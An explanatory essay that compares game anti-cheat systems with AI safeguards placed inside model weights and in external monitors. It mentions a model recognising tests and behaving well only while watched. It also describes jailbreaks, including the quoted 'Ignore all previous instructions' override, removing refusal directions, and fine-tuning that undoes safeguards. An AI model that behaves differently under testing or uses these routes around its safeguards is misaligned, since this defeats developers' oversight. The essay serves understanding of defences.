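# AI Safeguards Inside the Model and Outside It, Compared with Game Anti-Cheat Systems

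## Who controls the machine that runs the check

Anti-cheat systems are the programs and server rules that game companies use to stop players from taking advantages a game does not allow. AI safeguards are the measures that developers use to stop an AI model from helping people do serious harm, or from doing harm on its own. In both fields, defenders must decide where to put the check. A game company can inspect the player's computer, or it can judge only the data that reaches its own machines. An AI developer can train protective behaviour into the model, or run separate programs that read the model's inputs and outputs.

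Online games have more than 25 years of experience with this choice, and for most of that time their own customers have been attacking them. Few publications compare that experience with AI safeguards. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the think tank CNAS, cites games' use of a security chip as a precedent for controls built into AI chips. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) draws its lessons for AI from computer security rather than from games.

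In games, how well an anti-cheat check works depends heavily on who controls the machine that runs it. This became clear in the last days of 1999, during an argument about the shooter Quake.

### The Quake source release

On 21 December 1999 the studio id Software published the complete source code of several versions of its 1996 game Quake, including QuakeWorld, the one for internet play. It released the code under the GPL, a free-software licence. According to the studio's release notes, which Steve Gibson reprinted in *Quake Source Released*, the licence essentially let people do anything with the code, even sell the result, as long as they published the source of any new version they distributed. People were still playing these games online, and some promptly used the code to build copies that let them cheat.

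Quake divides its work between two kinds of program, the client and the server. The client is the copy of the game on the player's own computer. It draws the world, plays the sounds and sends the player's movements and shots to the server. All the players connect to the server, which is run by a company or, as often with Quake, by whoever wants to host a match. It keeps the shared record of where everybody is and who has hit whom.

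On Christmas Day, John Carmack (1999), id's lead programmer, addressed the complaints in his .plan file, a public work log. He wrote that players had to trust the server, because its operator could always have added a line of code that changed the damage he took. But the server still had to verify that each client was an acceptable version before letting it connect. It could not rely on the client's own report, since a hacked client "can just tell you what you want to hear."

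Carmack was drawing what security engineers call a trust boundary, which separates the machines the defender controls from those an attacker may control. In Quake, the boundary ran between the server and every client. A checksum, version number or declaration of honesty from a machine outside the defender's control is only as trustworthy as the person who controls that machine.

The research literature calls that person a man-at-the-end attacker, meaning an attacker who owns the machine on which the protected software runs. *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* (Canavese, Regano and colleagues, 2020) explains that this attacker can run the program inside a simulator, stop it with a debugger, read and rewrite its memory, and switch off security features of the operating system. The defender therefore cannot rely on anything else on that device, and is left with protection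 built into the program itself and protection on the defender's own servers. Protection built into the program makes an attack slower and more expensive but seldom prevents it.

Antivirus software works under easier conditions than anti-cheat software because the computer's owner wants it to succeed. A cheater, according to the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market*, "will help the attack succeed rather than try to prevent it."

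But most cheaters are weaker than the textbook attacker. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the Birmingham announcement, describes a customer who downloads a finished cheat and runs it on an ordinary copy of Windows. Windows should keep the cheat out of the kernel, the core of the operating system, because Microsoft has not signed it, whereas Microsoft may well have signed the anti-cheat program. Kernel-level anti-cheat exists to exploit that difference by running with the operating system's own privileges on the player's computer.

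### Three kinds of cheat

Carmack followed his Christmas note with longer posts on the technology forum Slashdot, which the *John Carmack Archive* (2008) preserves. A year later, the programmer Seth Schoen listed much the same distinctions in *Open Source *Game* Programming License* (2001), a post to a mailing list about software licences. He separated cheats by what the altered client does: it reports a false game state, shows the player more than they should see, or plays better than a human can.

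A client might report false state, such as that its player has unlimited ammunition or was never hit. Quake already prevented this with a server-authoritative design, in which the client only sends inputs and the server computes every result that counts. Carmack described Quake's clients as relatively dumb. An altered client could send any number of requests to fire an empty gun, but the server tracked the ammunition and would not fire it.

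Some later games were less strict. In an interview published by USENIX, the security author Gary McGraw describes how World of Warcraft, which then had over nine million players, let the client control each character's position, so a cheater could move a character by writing in new coordinates. *Security and cheat mitigation tactics*, a current guide for developers on the game platform Roblox, opens with the rule "Never trust the client" and uses the example of a player buying a can of cola. The server must check the true price, the player's money and the character's distance from the shop before completing the sale.

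Quake's server sent each client everything in the "potentially visible set", which included opponents the player could not see yet but might see in a moment. It did this because it sent updates at intervals, and a player could come round a corner between two updates. Schoen adds that the client also needed these opponents' positions to make footsteps and gunfire seem to come from the right place. An honest client held the data but did not draw the hidden opponents.

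A dishonest client could show the player information the game meant to hide, such as opponents behind walls, a cheat known as a wallhack. A proxy, a program placed between client and server to read the traffic, could display the same positions in a separate window without any change to the client. Cruder versions altered the artwork, turning every opponent bright white and deleting the shadows from a level. Carmack observed that some people would consider turning up the screen's brightness a step in the same direction.

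An aimbot is a cheat that aims for the player with superhuman skill. In Quake, the cheater usually steered through the level while the program did the shooting. Carmack thought aimbots were the worst cheats and ruined the game for most people in the match. Servers have trouble catching them because the client truthfully reports turns and shots, which the game allows.

A server can still look for sequences of moves that no human would produce. This is called behavioural detection, and it finds cheats from what a player does, without inspecting the computer. Carmack expected an arms race in which detectors would sooner or later flag very good human players as "subtle bots." In today's terms, he was predicting a problem with the false positive rate, the share of innocent cases that a detector flags. Schoen was more pessimistic. He accepted that false state and hidden information might be protocol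 flaws that better design could fix, but thought nobody could detect or prevent superhuman skill in general.

### A closed verifier, or less to steal

Carmack's remedy was to put a secret back into a game that no longer had any. Because the GPL obliged anyone who distributed a new version to publish its code, the check could not hide inside Quake itself. He proposed two separate closed-source programs, one for the client's side and one for the server's. Each would do three jobs:

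- load the game and compute a digest of its program file, a kind of fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file;
- exchange that evidence with its counterpart over an encrypted connection before play began;
- stay involved afterwards, so that a cheater could not pass the test with a clean copy and then hijack the connection.

Each server's operator would decide which versions to admit. Carmack believed this would make Quake safer than it was at release, because players had been patching the original program file by hand and those patches would no longer work.

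Carmack acknowledged that the closed programs could not stop all cheating. Someone could take them apart, as they could have taken apart the original game. Someone could also leave the game untouched and write an aimbot at the device-driver level that read the picture on its way to the screen and fed back mouse movements. When other posters said that an older game, Netrek, had solved the problem by approving particular copies of its client, Carmack answered that Netrek had too few players to be worth attacking, and that with a couple of million it would have cheat proxies too. He thought a designer could only make cheating take more effort, which would deter some people, because fewer will pick through a disassembled protocol than will edit a file and recompile it.

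Eric Raymond, a leading advocate of open-source software, disagreed in a Slashdot essay, *ESR on Quake 1 Open Source Troubles*. He accepted that Quake was right not to trust the client about ammunition, just as a bank does not ask the customer's software for the balance. But Quake sent that same client the positions of hidden players, which broke what he called the first rule of good security design, minimum disclosure. If Quake had withheld those positions, the client could not have revealed them. Raymond argued that closing the source would only obscure the leak, because a proxy could also read a closed client's traffic. Carmack agreed with him on that point.

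Carmack had read the essay in draft, and Raymond printed his reply. He said that with a delay under 100 milliseconds and a very steady connection, the server could have avoided sending any extra information. With modems, and delays of 200 to 400 milliseconds, "it just plain wouldn't work." If the server waited until a player had rounded a corner to send the position of an opponent standing there, the player's movement would have to reach the server and the opponent's position would have to travel back. At a delay of 300 milliseconds, the opponent would be invisible for almost a third of a second, long enough for the player to lose the fight. In his own posts, Carmack described the effect as players blinking in and out of view.

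Raymond was right that the leak existed before anyone published the code. His larger conclusion, that an open-source Quake would have been designed without it, is much weaker. Readers commented under the essay that the limit came from the modem, not the licence. One, who ran a Quake server, remembered the original version, in which every movement waited for the server. He said he would rather risk meeting a cheater than go back to a 250-millisecond lag on everything he did.

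Faster connections have reduced this conflict but not removed it. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) finds that strict "do not trust the client" designs still require more server capacity and extra trips across the network, and that many commercial games therefore trust the client to some extent.

### Where an AI safeguard can sit

An AI model that writes text or code consists mostly of its weights, the many numbers, fixed by training, that determine its output for a given input. Developers can put a safeguard in the weights or outside them.

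An in-model safeguard is a protective behaviour or a gap in knowledge that comes from training and is stored in the model's weights. The usual behaviour is refusing dangerous requests. A developer can create a gap in knowledge by, for example, removing texts about weapons from the training data. An external monitor is a separate system that reads a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning, actions or activations (its internal numerical states while it works) and can flag or block them. Many monitors are classifiers, smaller models that label a text or request as allowed or disallowed. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads activations instead of text.

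In *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides its members' measures along similar lines. Some change the model by limiting what it knows or training how it responds. Others leave the model unchanged, such as detection systems and controls on who may use it or what it may reach. Members normally combine several of these measures rather than rely on any one.

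Where the weights are kept is a separate question. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines, and people use it over a network. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases.

| | The defender runs the machine | The attacker runs the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Check inside the weights** | A hosted model with refusal training. The attacker can send it inputs and read its outputs. | A downloaded open-weight model with the same training. The attacker can retrain it. |
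| **Check outside the weights** | A classifier, activation probe or account check around a hosted model. The attacker has to get past it over the network. | A filter that the developer ships along with open weights. The attacker can leave it out. |

As the table shows, whether a safeguard is inside or outside the weights does not determine who controls the machine it runs on, so in-model safeguards do not always correspond to client-side anti-cheat, or external monitors to the game server. The weights of a hosted model sit on the defender's machine, and a user can no more delete the refusals from them than a Quake player could refill his ammunition on the server. Filters released with an open-weight model (the bottom-right cell) run on the user's machine. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such filters valuable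 to release but trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. In this case, the in-model safeguard is harder to remove, because doing so takes at least some retraining.

The right-hand column covers the man-at-the-end attacker, whose position resembles that of a Quake player using a wallhack. If an open-weight model contains dangerous information but has been trained to refuse to reveal it, the information is already on the attacker's disk, just as the Quake client already holds in memory the opponent behind the wall whom it does not draw.

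The comparison with games is looser when the developer owns the machine that runs the model. Quake's server accepted a small set of moves and applied exact rules to them. A language model accepts any text, and its refusals are learned tendencies rather than coded rules. It also receives the developer's instructions and the user's words in the same stream, and as Williams-King and colleagues put it, the inputs are also commands. For 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" was enough to override developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models. An input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent is a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. A person who types a jailbreak stays on their own side of the trust boundary but has found an input that the model on the other side handles badly. Owning the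 machine doesn't prevent this, but it lets the developer see the attempt and repair the fault.

Some developers sell fine-tuning, which is further training of a hosted model on the customer's own examples. The developer still controls the machine, but the customer can now influence the model's weights, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have also broken safeguards this way.

### The three parties a safeguard may face

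**The user of a hosted model** has the weakest position. He sees little besides inputs and outputs, while the company hosting the model can ask who he is, watch for misuse, close his account and change the model overnight. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version.

**The holder of the weights** is the man at the end. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was drawing over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI cannot recall any copy. They write that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so resistance to tampering can only make the job onerous. Carmack said something similar about cheat protection in 1999. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many people who download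 a model will have neither the skill nor the wish to strip its safeguards, and focuses its concern on the few who are highly motivated. The same review adds that an attacker can study an open-weight model at leisure to find weaknesses that also work on similar closed ones, so the two columns of the table are not fully separate.

**The model itself** is the third party, and it has no real counterpart in games, since a Quake client has no aims apart from those of the person running it. A model working with some independence might pursue something its developer did not intend. The Frontier Model Forum notes that detection systems can look for a model's own misbehaviour as well as misuse by people. Here the developer owns the hardware, the network and the logs, and has to check the program running on them. If the model's own training is the only safeguard, the developer is in the position of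 a game server that relies on the client to report its own cheating. Tests do not fully solve the problem because, as Williams-King and colleagues warn, a capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. An external monitor adds a separate check, but its independence depends on what it reads. A log of the commands that ran on the developer's machine depends much less on the model's honesty than an explanation the model wrote.

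## Anti-cheat checks on the player's own computer

Carmack's plan for closed verifiers soon had commercial equivalents. Even Balance released PunkBuster in 2000, Valve added Valve Anti-Cheat to Counter-Strike in 2002, and BattlEye followed in 2004. By 2005 Blizzard was running Warden with World of Warcraft. Easy Anti-Cheat came later and has belonged to Epic Games since 2018. Riot Games released Vanguard with its shooter Valorant in 2020. All of these programs run at least partly on the cheater's own computer, and both cheats and anti-cheat programs have moved into increasingly privileged parts of it.

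### Files, known cheats and memory

In the simplest check, the anti-cheat program hashes each of the game's files and compares the result with the publisher's list, which exposes altered artwork or a patched program. Easy Anti-Cheat still does this. It downloads a signed catalogue, checks each file as the game opens it, and keeps players whose files do not match out of online play (Dorner and Klausner, 2024, *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*). But a cheat can instead change the game after Windows has loaded it into memory, and hashing the files on disk does not detect that change.

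Scans for known cheats work like antivirus software, searching the computer for the names, window titles or byte patterns of cheats the company has already collected. In 2005 the security researcher Greg Hoglund reported that Warden read the title of every open window and sampled the memory of other running programs, then compared hashes of what it found with a list of banned hashes. BattlEye's server sends most of its patterns to the client during play. BattlEye also looks for open connections to cheat sellers' servers, because commercial cheats check online that the customer has paid. Sellers get past these scans by changing the cheat until it no longer matches, and the company may never obtain a copy of a cheat with only a few users.

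Memory checks look for signs of interference from any cheat. BattlEye searches the game's memory for executable code that doesn't belong to any file Windows has loaded. It also searches for hooks, which redirect the game's function calls to someone else's code. When it finds something, it reports it to the server, which may send more scanning modules to that player's machine before anyone decides on a ban.

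Some of BattlEye's checks test whether the information it gets is genuine. It requests a list of the visible windows and treats the list as falsified if it has fewer than two entries. It also pauses for one second and sends a report if the game's clock has advanced by more than 1.2 seconds, which can mean that a cheat is speeding up the game or that the game is running inside a virtual machine.

Obfuscation makes the game harder to reverse-engineer. For instance, the game can encrypt its code and decrypt each function just before it runs, or move a value such as the player's health to a new memory address whenever the value changes. Obfuscation doesn't detect or report anything. The processor can only run decrypted code, so an attacker can wait until the game has decrypted it. Constant encryption and decryption also slow the game down.

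Samuli Lehtonen compared these methods in a 2020 master's thesis, and *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* reprints his ratings. He rated resistance to tampering on a scale of 1 to 4. File hashing and known-cheat scans got a 1, code encryption and memory obfuscation a 2, and a kernel driver a 3. Only server-side designs got a 4. These ratings are one author's judgements rather than measurements, but they follow the order in which companies adopted the methods.

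### Why both sides moved into the kernel

An ordinary program relies on Windows for information about what is in memory and what else is running, and a cheat with kernel privileges can change that information. Phillip Koskinas writes in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*, an article for Riot's players, that an anti-cheat program could not notice "if Windows itself is the cheat". Anti-cheat companies therefore installed kernel drivers of their own.

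Easy Anti-Cheat's driver logs every other driver on the system and looks for programs that have gained access to the game's memory. Easy Anti-Cheat sends an encrypted copy of the log to the company's servers. The game will not start in a virtual machine or while BattlEye's driver is running.

Windows is supposed to admit only signed drivers to the kernel, but some signed drivers have flaws that let other code in too. Koskinas says there are hundreds of these drivers. Microsoft cannot block many of them without disabling hardware that people still use, such as a keyboard whose maker has gone out of business.

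Cheat makers quickly exploited these flaws, and anti-cheat companies soon responded. *Watching the Watchers*, a talk by Collins, Muench and Chothia at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, lists four such drivers that ransomware gangs and other criminals had used, and reports that several anti-cheat systems blocked all four. Microsoft has since reduced the supply of such drivers. According to its *The Windows Driver Policy*, Windows stopped trusting an older class of signed drivers by default in April 2026.

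The order in which drivers loaded then mattered, because a cheater could load a vulnerable driver before the game, use it to install a cheat and remove it before the anti-cheat program started. Vanguard's driver therefore started with Windows. It kept a list of the vulnerable drivers that cheaters favoured and shut itself down if one loaded, and Valorant would not run again until the player rebooted. If Vanguard's driver was still running when the game launched, Riot knew that nothing on the list had loaded since startup.

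Dorner and Klausner found that the anti-cheat driver of FACEIT, an independent platform for ranked matches, starts when the operating system does, although Koskinas calls this unique to Vanguard.

In April 2020, secret club's *Why anti-cheat software utilize kernel drivers* (2020) described numerous Reddit threads about Vanguard's release. It also explained that its writer did not work for Riot, after someone posted his LinkedIn page. Some cheat makers, meanwhile, moved to bootkits, programs that alter Windows while it is still loading, before any driver can monitor it.

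### Evidence from a chip

To keep bootkits out, game companies turned to security features that PC makers had already built into the hardware. Secure Boot makes the computer's firmware check the signature on the program that loads Windows. A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a chip, or a protected part of the processor, that holds keys the operating system cannot read. As the computer starts, it adds a digest of each piece of software to a record in the TPM. Software can add to that record but cannot rewrite it. In a process called attestation, the TPM signs the record so that someone else can check it.

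Microsoft's *Introducing Windows Defender System Guard runtime attestation* (2018) already listed anti-cheat among the technology's possible uses, along with banking apps.

Attestation partially answers Carmack's objection that a hacked client can report whatever the server will accept, because the report now carries a signature from a component that the player owns but cannot easily control. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) explains that cheaters can manipulate a check on the PC itself to report no problems, so Call of Duty has Microsoft's servers do the checking. Since Season 04, in June 2026, players whose PCs fail have been put in a separate matchmaking pool, where they have one playlist in each of two games and cannot play with console players.

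Cheat makers adapt to new detections, as EA found with Battlefield 6. The company publishes a "match infection rate", its estimate of the share of matches affected by at least one cheater. EA's anti-cheat report for May 2026 (EA_Rtas, *Battlefield 6*) gave a peak of 5.61% on 11 May. EA turned on several new detections the next day, and by 19 May the rate had fallen to 3.14%. Most cheat developers then switched to faking compliance with the TPM requirement, and by the end of the month the rate was back up to 5.09%.

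EA had known about the fakes but let them through because some motherboard makers had implemented the TPM incompletely, and a strict rule would have locked out honest owners of those boards. Cheaters used this exception, so they didn't have to break the chip's cryptography. The manufacturers' fixes didn't let EA close the gap until late August. By then, according to EA's *Battlefield 6* update of August 2026, 98.76% of players complied fully, and most of the rest were faking compliance or had links to cheating or bots.

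### Cheats outside the computer

Even a correct attestation covers only the software that started on that machine. A card inside the PC can use direct memory access (DMA) to read the PC's memory without going through the processor, then send the contents to a second PC. The cheat runs on the second PC and can display every opponent's position. A scan of the first PC finds no cheat program because none is there.

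Anti-cheat software instead looks for the card by examining every connected device, and it disables known cheating hardware. Card makers responded by disguising the cards as devices such as network adapters, so the checks now also test whether a device behaves like the type of hardware it appears to be, as Collins and colleagues explained.

A more general defence uses the IOMMU, a hardware unit between devices and memory that can block devices from reading the game's memory. Riot has required it of high-ranked Valorant players whom it caught using DMA. Some common devices do not yet work properly with the IOMMU, which leaves gaps. Firmware has also left gaps. Sheep Esports' *VALORANT* reported that in December 2025 Riot disclosed a flaw in many modern motherboards that gave DMA hardware a chance to insert code before Windows, and possibly Vanguard, had loaded. Riot began blocking some players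 from the game until they updated their firmware.

Koskinas says kernel cheats remain the most popular kind in Riot's games because DMA cheats usually need extra hardware. One peripheral Koskinas mentions costs $6,000.

A pixelbot analyses the picture on the screen and sends mouse movements or clicks, in some versions from a separate microcontroller. It does not need to read the game's memory. Carmack expected a cheat like this in 1999. Client-side checks can look for the device or the script, but if they miss it, the company can detect the bot only from the player's behaviour.

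### Different copies and hidden memory

Collins and colleagues described two defences that aim to make a successful attack less useful.

One defense gives each player a differently built copy of the game. A cheat normally finds a value such as the player's health by following a fixed chain of distances from the start of the program. When a game update changes those distances, the cheat maker has to work out the new chain. In the system described in the talk, every player starts with the same base copy, receives an individual patch on first running it, and gets further patches at fairly regular intervals. Each patch shifts the distances, changes the keys and routines that decrypt data, and reshuffles the code.

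A cheat maker can then write a separate cheat for each copy, or a more complicated one that finds the parts it needs wherever they have moved, but either takes longer. This defence especially hurts cheat sellers, because they need one product to work for thousands of customers.

Cheaters have begun to benefit from variety too. Koskinas writes that AI coding agents have led to more cheats than ever, many of them unique to one user. A list of known cheats does little to stop these, and Vanguard concentrates on how cheats get into the kernel.

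The other defence hides important values from everyone except selected parts of the game. Windows gives each running program its own page map, a table that translates the program's memory addresses into places in physical memory. A processor register points to the current map, and Windows changes it whenever the processor switches to another program. Vanguard intercepts that switch and checks three things:

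- whether the new memory map is Valorant's;
- whether the thread about to run, a single sequence of instructions within a program, belongs to Valorant;
- whether that thread is on an approved list.

If all three hold, Vanguard loads a secret second map that lets approved threads read values such as opponents' locations and health. Any other thread gets the ordinary map, which omits those values, so even a cheat inside the game's own process cannot find them by searching its memory. The values are still in physical memory, which is one reason DMA cards remain a concern.

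Researchers have gone further with Intel's SGX, which can keep data in a region of memory that even the operating system cannot read. The systematic review describes BlackMirror, a prototype that moves Quake II's data about opponents and its visibility calculations into such a region and releases only what the player should see. Standard wallhacks no longer revealed anyone through walls, and the slowdown was measurable but tolerable. This addresses the leak that Carmack and Raymond argued over and does not require a faster network, but it makes the game depend on a particular processor feature.

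### What players give up

A rootkit is malicious software that gives an intruder access to a computer while staying hidden. Dorner and Klausner examined how closely four anti-cheat systems resemble rootkits. They drew seven criteria from research on rootkits and gave each system one point for every criterion it met, relying on published analyses by security researchers and cheat developers. They called a system rootkit-like if it scored four or more.

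| Criterion | BattlEye | Easy Anti-Cheat | FACEIT | Vanguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: hides from other software or resists inspection | no | no | yes | yes |
| Virtualisation: disguises its own code against analysis | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Time of execution: starts with the operating system or before it | no | no | yes | yes |
| Remote access: lets an outsider control the computer | yes | no | no | no |
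| Information exfiltration: sends data about the computer elsewhere | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Network manipulation: hides or alters network traffic | no | no | no | no |
| Removability: hard to remove completely | no | no | yes | no |
| **Score out of 7** | **3** | **2** | **5** | **4** |

The scores measure similarity of technique and are a poor guide to harm. Flame, a rootkit that Kaspersky Lab detected in the Middle East in 2012, also scores five. Every system gets the virtualisation point, which ordinary copy protection might also get. FACEIT gets its removability point because it lacks clear instructions for removing everything. Vanguard gets no point for remote access, although Riot can disable or uninstall it remotely, and Dorner and Klausner themselves warn that an attacker who hijacked this feature would gain access to the kernel.

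The details behind the scores are more troubling than the totals. Easy Anti-Cheat sends its driver logs whether or not anyone suspects the player. BattlEye reports on all running processes and scans for ordinary programs such as the file compressor 7-Zip. FACEIT told players to turn off memory integrity, a Windows feature that protects the kernel from unauthorised code. Collins and colleagues found that Vanguard disables parts of PatchGuard, Windows' own defence against changes to the kernel, so that it can modify the kernel to catch code secretly loaded there. Players who install these systems must trust both the company's intentions and its programming, since a flaw in a kernel driver exposes the whole machine.

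European law may require players' informed consent for some anti-cheat checks, not just a line in the terms of service. The EU's ePrivacy Directive allows a company to read data on a user's device without consent only when this is strictly necessary for the service. According to the systematic review, the legal scholar Greidanus argues that scanning other programs or taking screenshots generally falls outside that exception and needs informed consent, while most game policies mention anti-cheat only vaguely.

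In *Microsoft's new gaming anti-cheat could ping your PC to the cloud*, Daniel Sims objects that remote attestation contacts Microsoft's servers when the PC starts and could further entrench systems that already tie games to Windows.

### The makers' reply

The companies' main defence is that their anti-cheat systems need to run in the kernel. EA's *Raising the Bar* (September 2026) argues that EA's Javelin system must run there to detect external cheats. Javelin runs only while a protected game is running, and uninstalls itself when the player removes the last such game.

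Riot has partly addressed the complaint about startup. On 24 June 2026, it began letting Vanguard load only when a Riot game starts on PCs that meet certain requirements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard adds an on-demand mode*. Microsoft made this possible with the Runtime Driver Attestation Report, a new Windows 11 feature that records each driver's name and digest in the TPM. Vanguard can therefore start late and still check which drivers loaded before it. By Dorner and Klausner's criteria, Vanguard would lose the point for time of execution on those PCs and drop to three, just below their threshold.

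The settings Riot requires include Secure Boot, a TPM, an IOMMU and memory integrity, a protection that FACEIT had asked players to disable. About 34% of Riot's players already had all the required settings on, and only about 3% lacked the hardware for them.

Vanguard's driver still runs in the kernel during play, though Microsoft would like games to rely on the kernel less. In a mid-2025 press report reposted by the forum user doc@fedia.io, Weston, speaking for Microsoft, said that many developers "would love to not have to maintain kernel stuff." The reporter added that this is harder for games than for other software because cheaters often tamper with their own machines to disable protections. So far Microsoft has given anti-cheat companies reasons to stop loading their drivers at boot, but no way to move out of the kernel.

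The companies also point to how few matches have cheaters. Riot says cheaters appear in about 0.7% of ranked PC matches in Valorant and League of Legends. Activision claimed that 99% of matches in the October 2025 test of Black Ops 7 had no cheaters, according to PC Gamer's *Activision anti-cheat team goes on another victory lap*. EA's figure for Battlefield 6's opening week was 98%, according to Windows Central's *Battlefield 6 says its kernel-level anticheat EA Javelin has been a huge success*.

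These percentages cannot be used for a ranking because Riot and EA count cheaters differently. Riot sorts its infected matches by the method each cheater was using when banned, so its count appears to leave out anyone it never caught. EA also includes players it only suspects. According to PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works*, EA counts cheaters it has not detected from a set of signals that includes reports from other players.

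Those player reports distorted the infection rate, which rose from 2.39% at the start of April 2026 to 6.59% at the end of June, according to EA's *Battlefield 6* report for June 2026 and earlier reports in the series. In August, EA said that part of a steady rise did not match any change in known cheating. Players had been reporting highly skilled opponents, especially helicopter pilots and vehicle crews, and EA changed the formula to exclude reported players who pass repeated reviews. The long rise is therefore weak evidence that Javelin was failing. The fall and rebound within May are more convincing, because the rate fell within days after the new detections and rose again within days after TPM fakes spread.

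EA reports that it prevented 26.7 million cheat attempts and protected 57.1 million players in the past year. One player can account for many of those attempts. EA also reports a false positive rate below 1% but doesn't say what it is a percentage of. One percent of all protected players would be 571,000 people, so EA probably means the share of its detections that were wrong, which is a much smaller number.

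### Why companies keep investing

After 25 years of client-side checks, people still cheat in every one of these games. Companies pay for the checks anyway, partly because the server cannot monitor what happens on the player's computer. A careful wallhack user sends the server only legal moves, so the server cannot distinguish him from a good player who guessed which corner to watch.

The server can withhold some information from a cheater, but Koskinas acknowledges that in a fast shooter it cannot withhold everything. It still has to send some positions early, as Quake's server did, and only a check on the player's computer can stop or detect a cheat program reading them there. A client-side check can also prevent the game from starting, whereas a server that looks for cheating in how people play can act only after the cheater has played against real people.

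The other reason for these checks is that they make cheating riskier and more expensive. Koskinas compares them to door locks and writes that "every hardware feature we require increases the cost of cheating." Simple cheats that load into the game now account for less than about 10% of the infected matches on Riot's PC games. Players who want to keep cheating must take more risk with their own computers, buy equipment or pay a specialist, and many will not bother. The Birmingham researchers tested this idea against the prices and reliability of cheats on sale.

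These checks depend on the game company's control of its servers. Valorant is of little use without Riot's servers, so Riot can require a new patch, a driver or a signed report from the TPM before it lets anyone play. The developer of an open-weight AI model cannot enforce checks this way on people who download it, because the model runs without connecting to the developer again.

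## Safeguards trained into the weights

The developer of an open-weight model can still train protective behaviour into the weights, and every copy the developer releases includes that training. Developers of hosted models use the same kinds of training.

### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. According to *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026), the weights then contain information about a large fraction of human knowledge. Some of that knowledge is dangerous, and pretraining does nothing to stop the model from passing it on. The model learns to refuse later, through fine-tuning on a much smaller set of examples.

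Developers can start by collecting requests that break their rules, writing the reply they want for each one, and adjusting the weights until the model tends to produce such replies. No collection covers everything people might ask, so developers also train on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they rated highly more likely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, call this method well established but warn that the ratings can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically wrong. In adversarial training, developers write their own attacks and train the model to refuse the requests inside them.

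Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so a developer can teach them the safety rules directly. OpenAI did this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, using deliberative alignment. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes the method's two stages. The model first learns from examples to recall the written safety rules and reason about them. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a second model judges the safety of its answers and supplies the reward. When Yamaguchi and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b about equipping a drug laboratory, the model placed the request under a policy on illicit behaviour in its chain of thought, and refused.

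Other reasoning models learn to refuse from another model. DeepSeek gave its large R1 model its own safety training stage, using a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts marked safe or unsafe. It then made smaller models through distillation, training existing models on about 800,000 of R1's outputs. Any refusals the smaller models learned at this stage came from imitating R1, and DeepSeek documented no separate safety training for them.

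### What changes inside the model

Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depended largely on a single direction in this space. *Minionese* (2026) recounts that removing the component along this direction from the activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

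Another finding of that period was that safety training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. A chat model without a chain of thought has to begin its reply immediately, and whether it opens with "Sorry" or "Sure" largely determines what follows. The two findings suggested that safety training left the dangerous knowledge in the model, behind a fairly weak barrier.

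Later research found that refusal involves more than a single direction. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction that tracks whether a request is harmful from one that produces the refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction and leave the harmfulness direction intact, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

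*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the activation directions for eleven categories of refusal. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, pairs typically scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. Pushing the model's activations along any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Removing one direction left other components of refusal in place. The single refusal direction described in 2024 now looks like a useful approximation to a shared core with several specialised parts.

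Chains of thought affected more than the geometry. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four open-weight reasoning models 1,946 clearly harmful or borderline prompts. Each model wrote up to five chains of thought per prompt, then five answers from each chain. StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing help).

If a model decided whether to refuse before it began to reason, its answer would not depend on which chain of reasoning came first. If instead one chain always leads to refusal and another always leads to help, the scores for that prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the scores within each chain have a standard deviation of zero. In all four models, the standard deviation was lower within a chain than across the whole prompt. In gpt-oss-20b, it averaged only 0.003 within a chain, so the reasoning almost completely determined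 the outcome.

They then took 32 prompts on which the outcome depended heavily on the chain and looked for the sentence that determined it. In a distilled DeepSeek model, it was often the first sentence. For a question about identity theft, two opening sentences meant nearly the same thing, but one presented the question as the model's own puzzle and the other as something a person was asking. Answers averaged 0.98 after the first opening and 0.00 after the second. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was determined more gradually over the chain.

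Those prompts were deliberately unusual, and the two models differ in more than their safety training. But the contrast would be expected if distillation had passed on habits of phrasing while deliberative alignment had taught a model to work through the request. Removing a refusal direction still made all four models more compliant, but less reliably than in older chat models, and it typically lowered their performance on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

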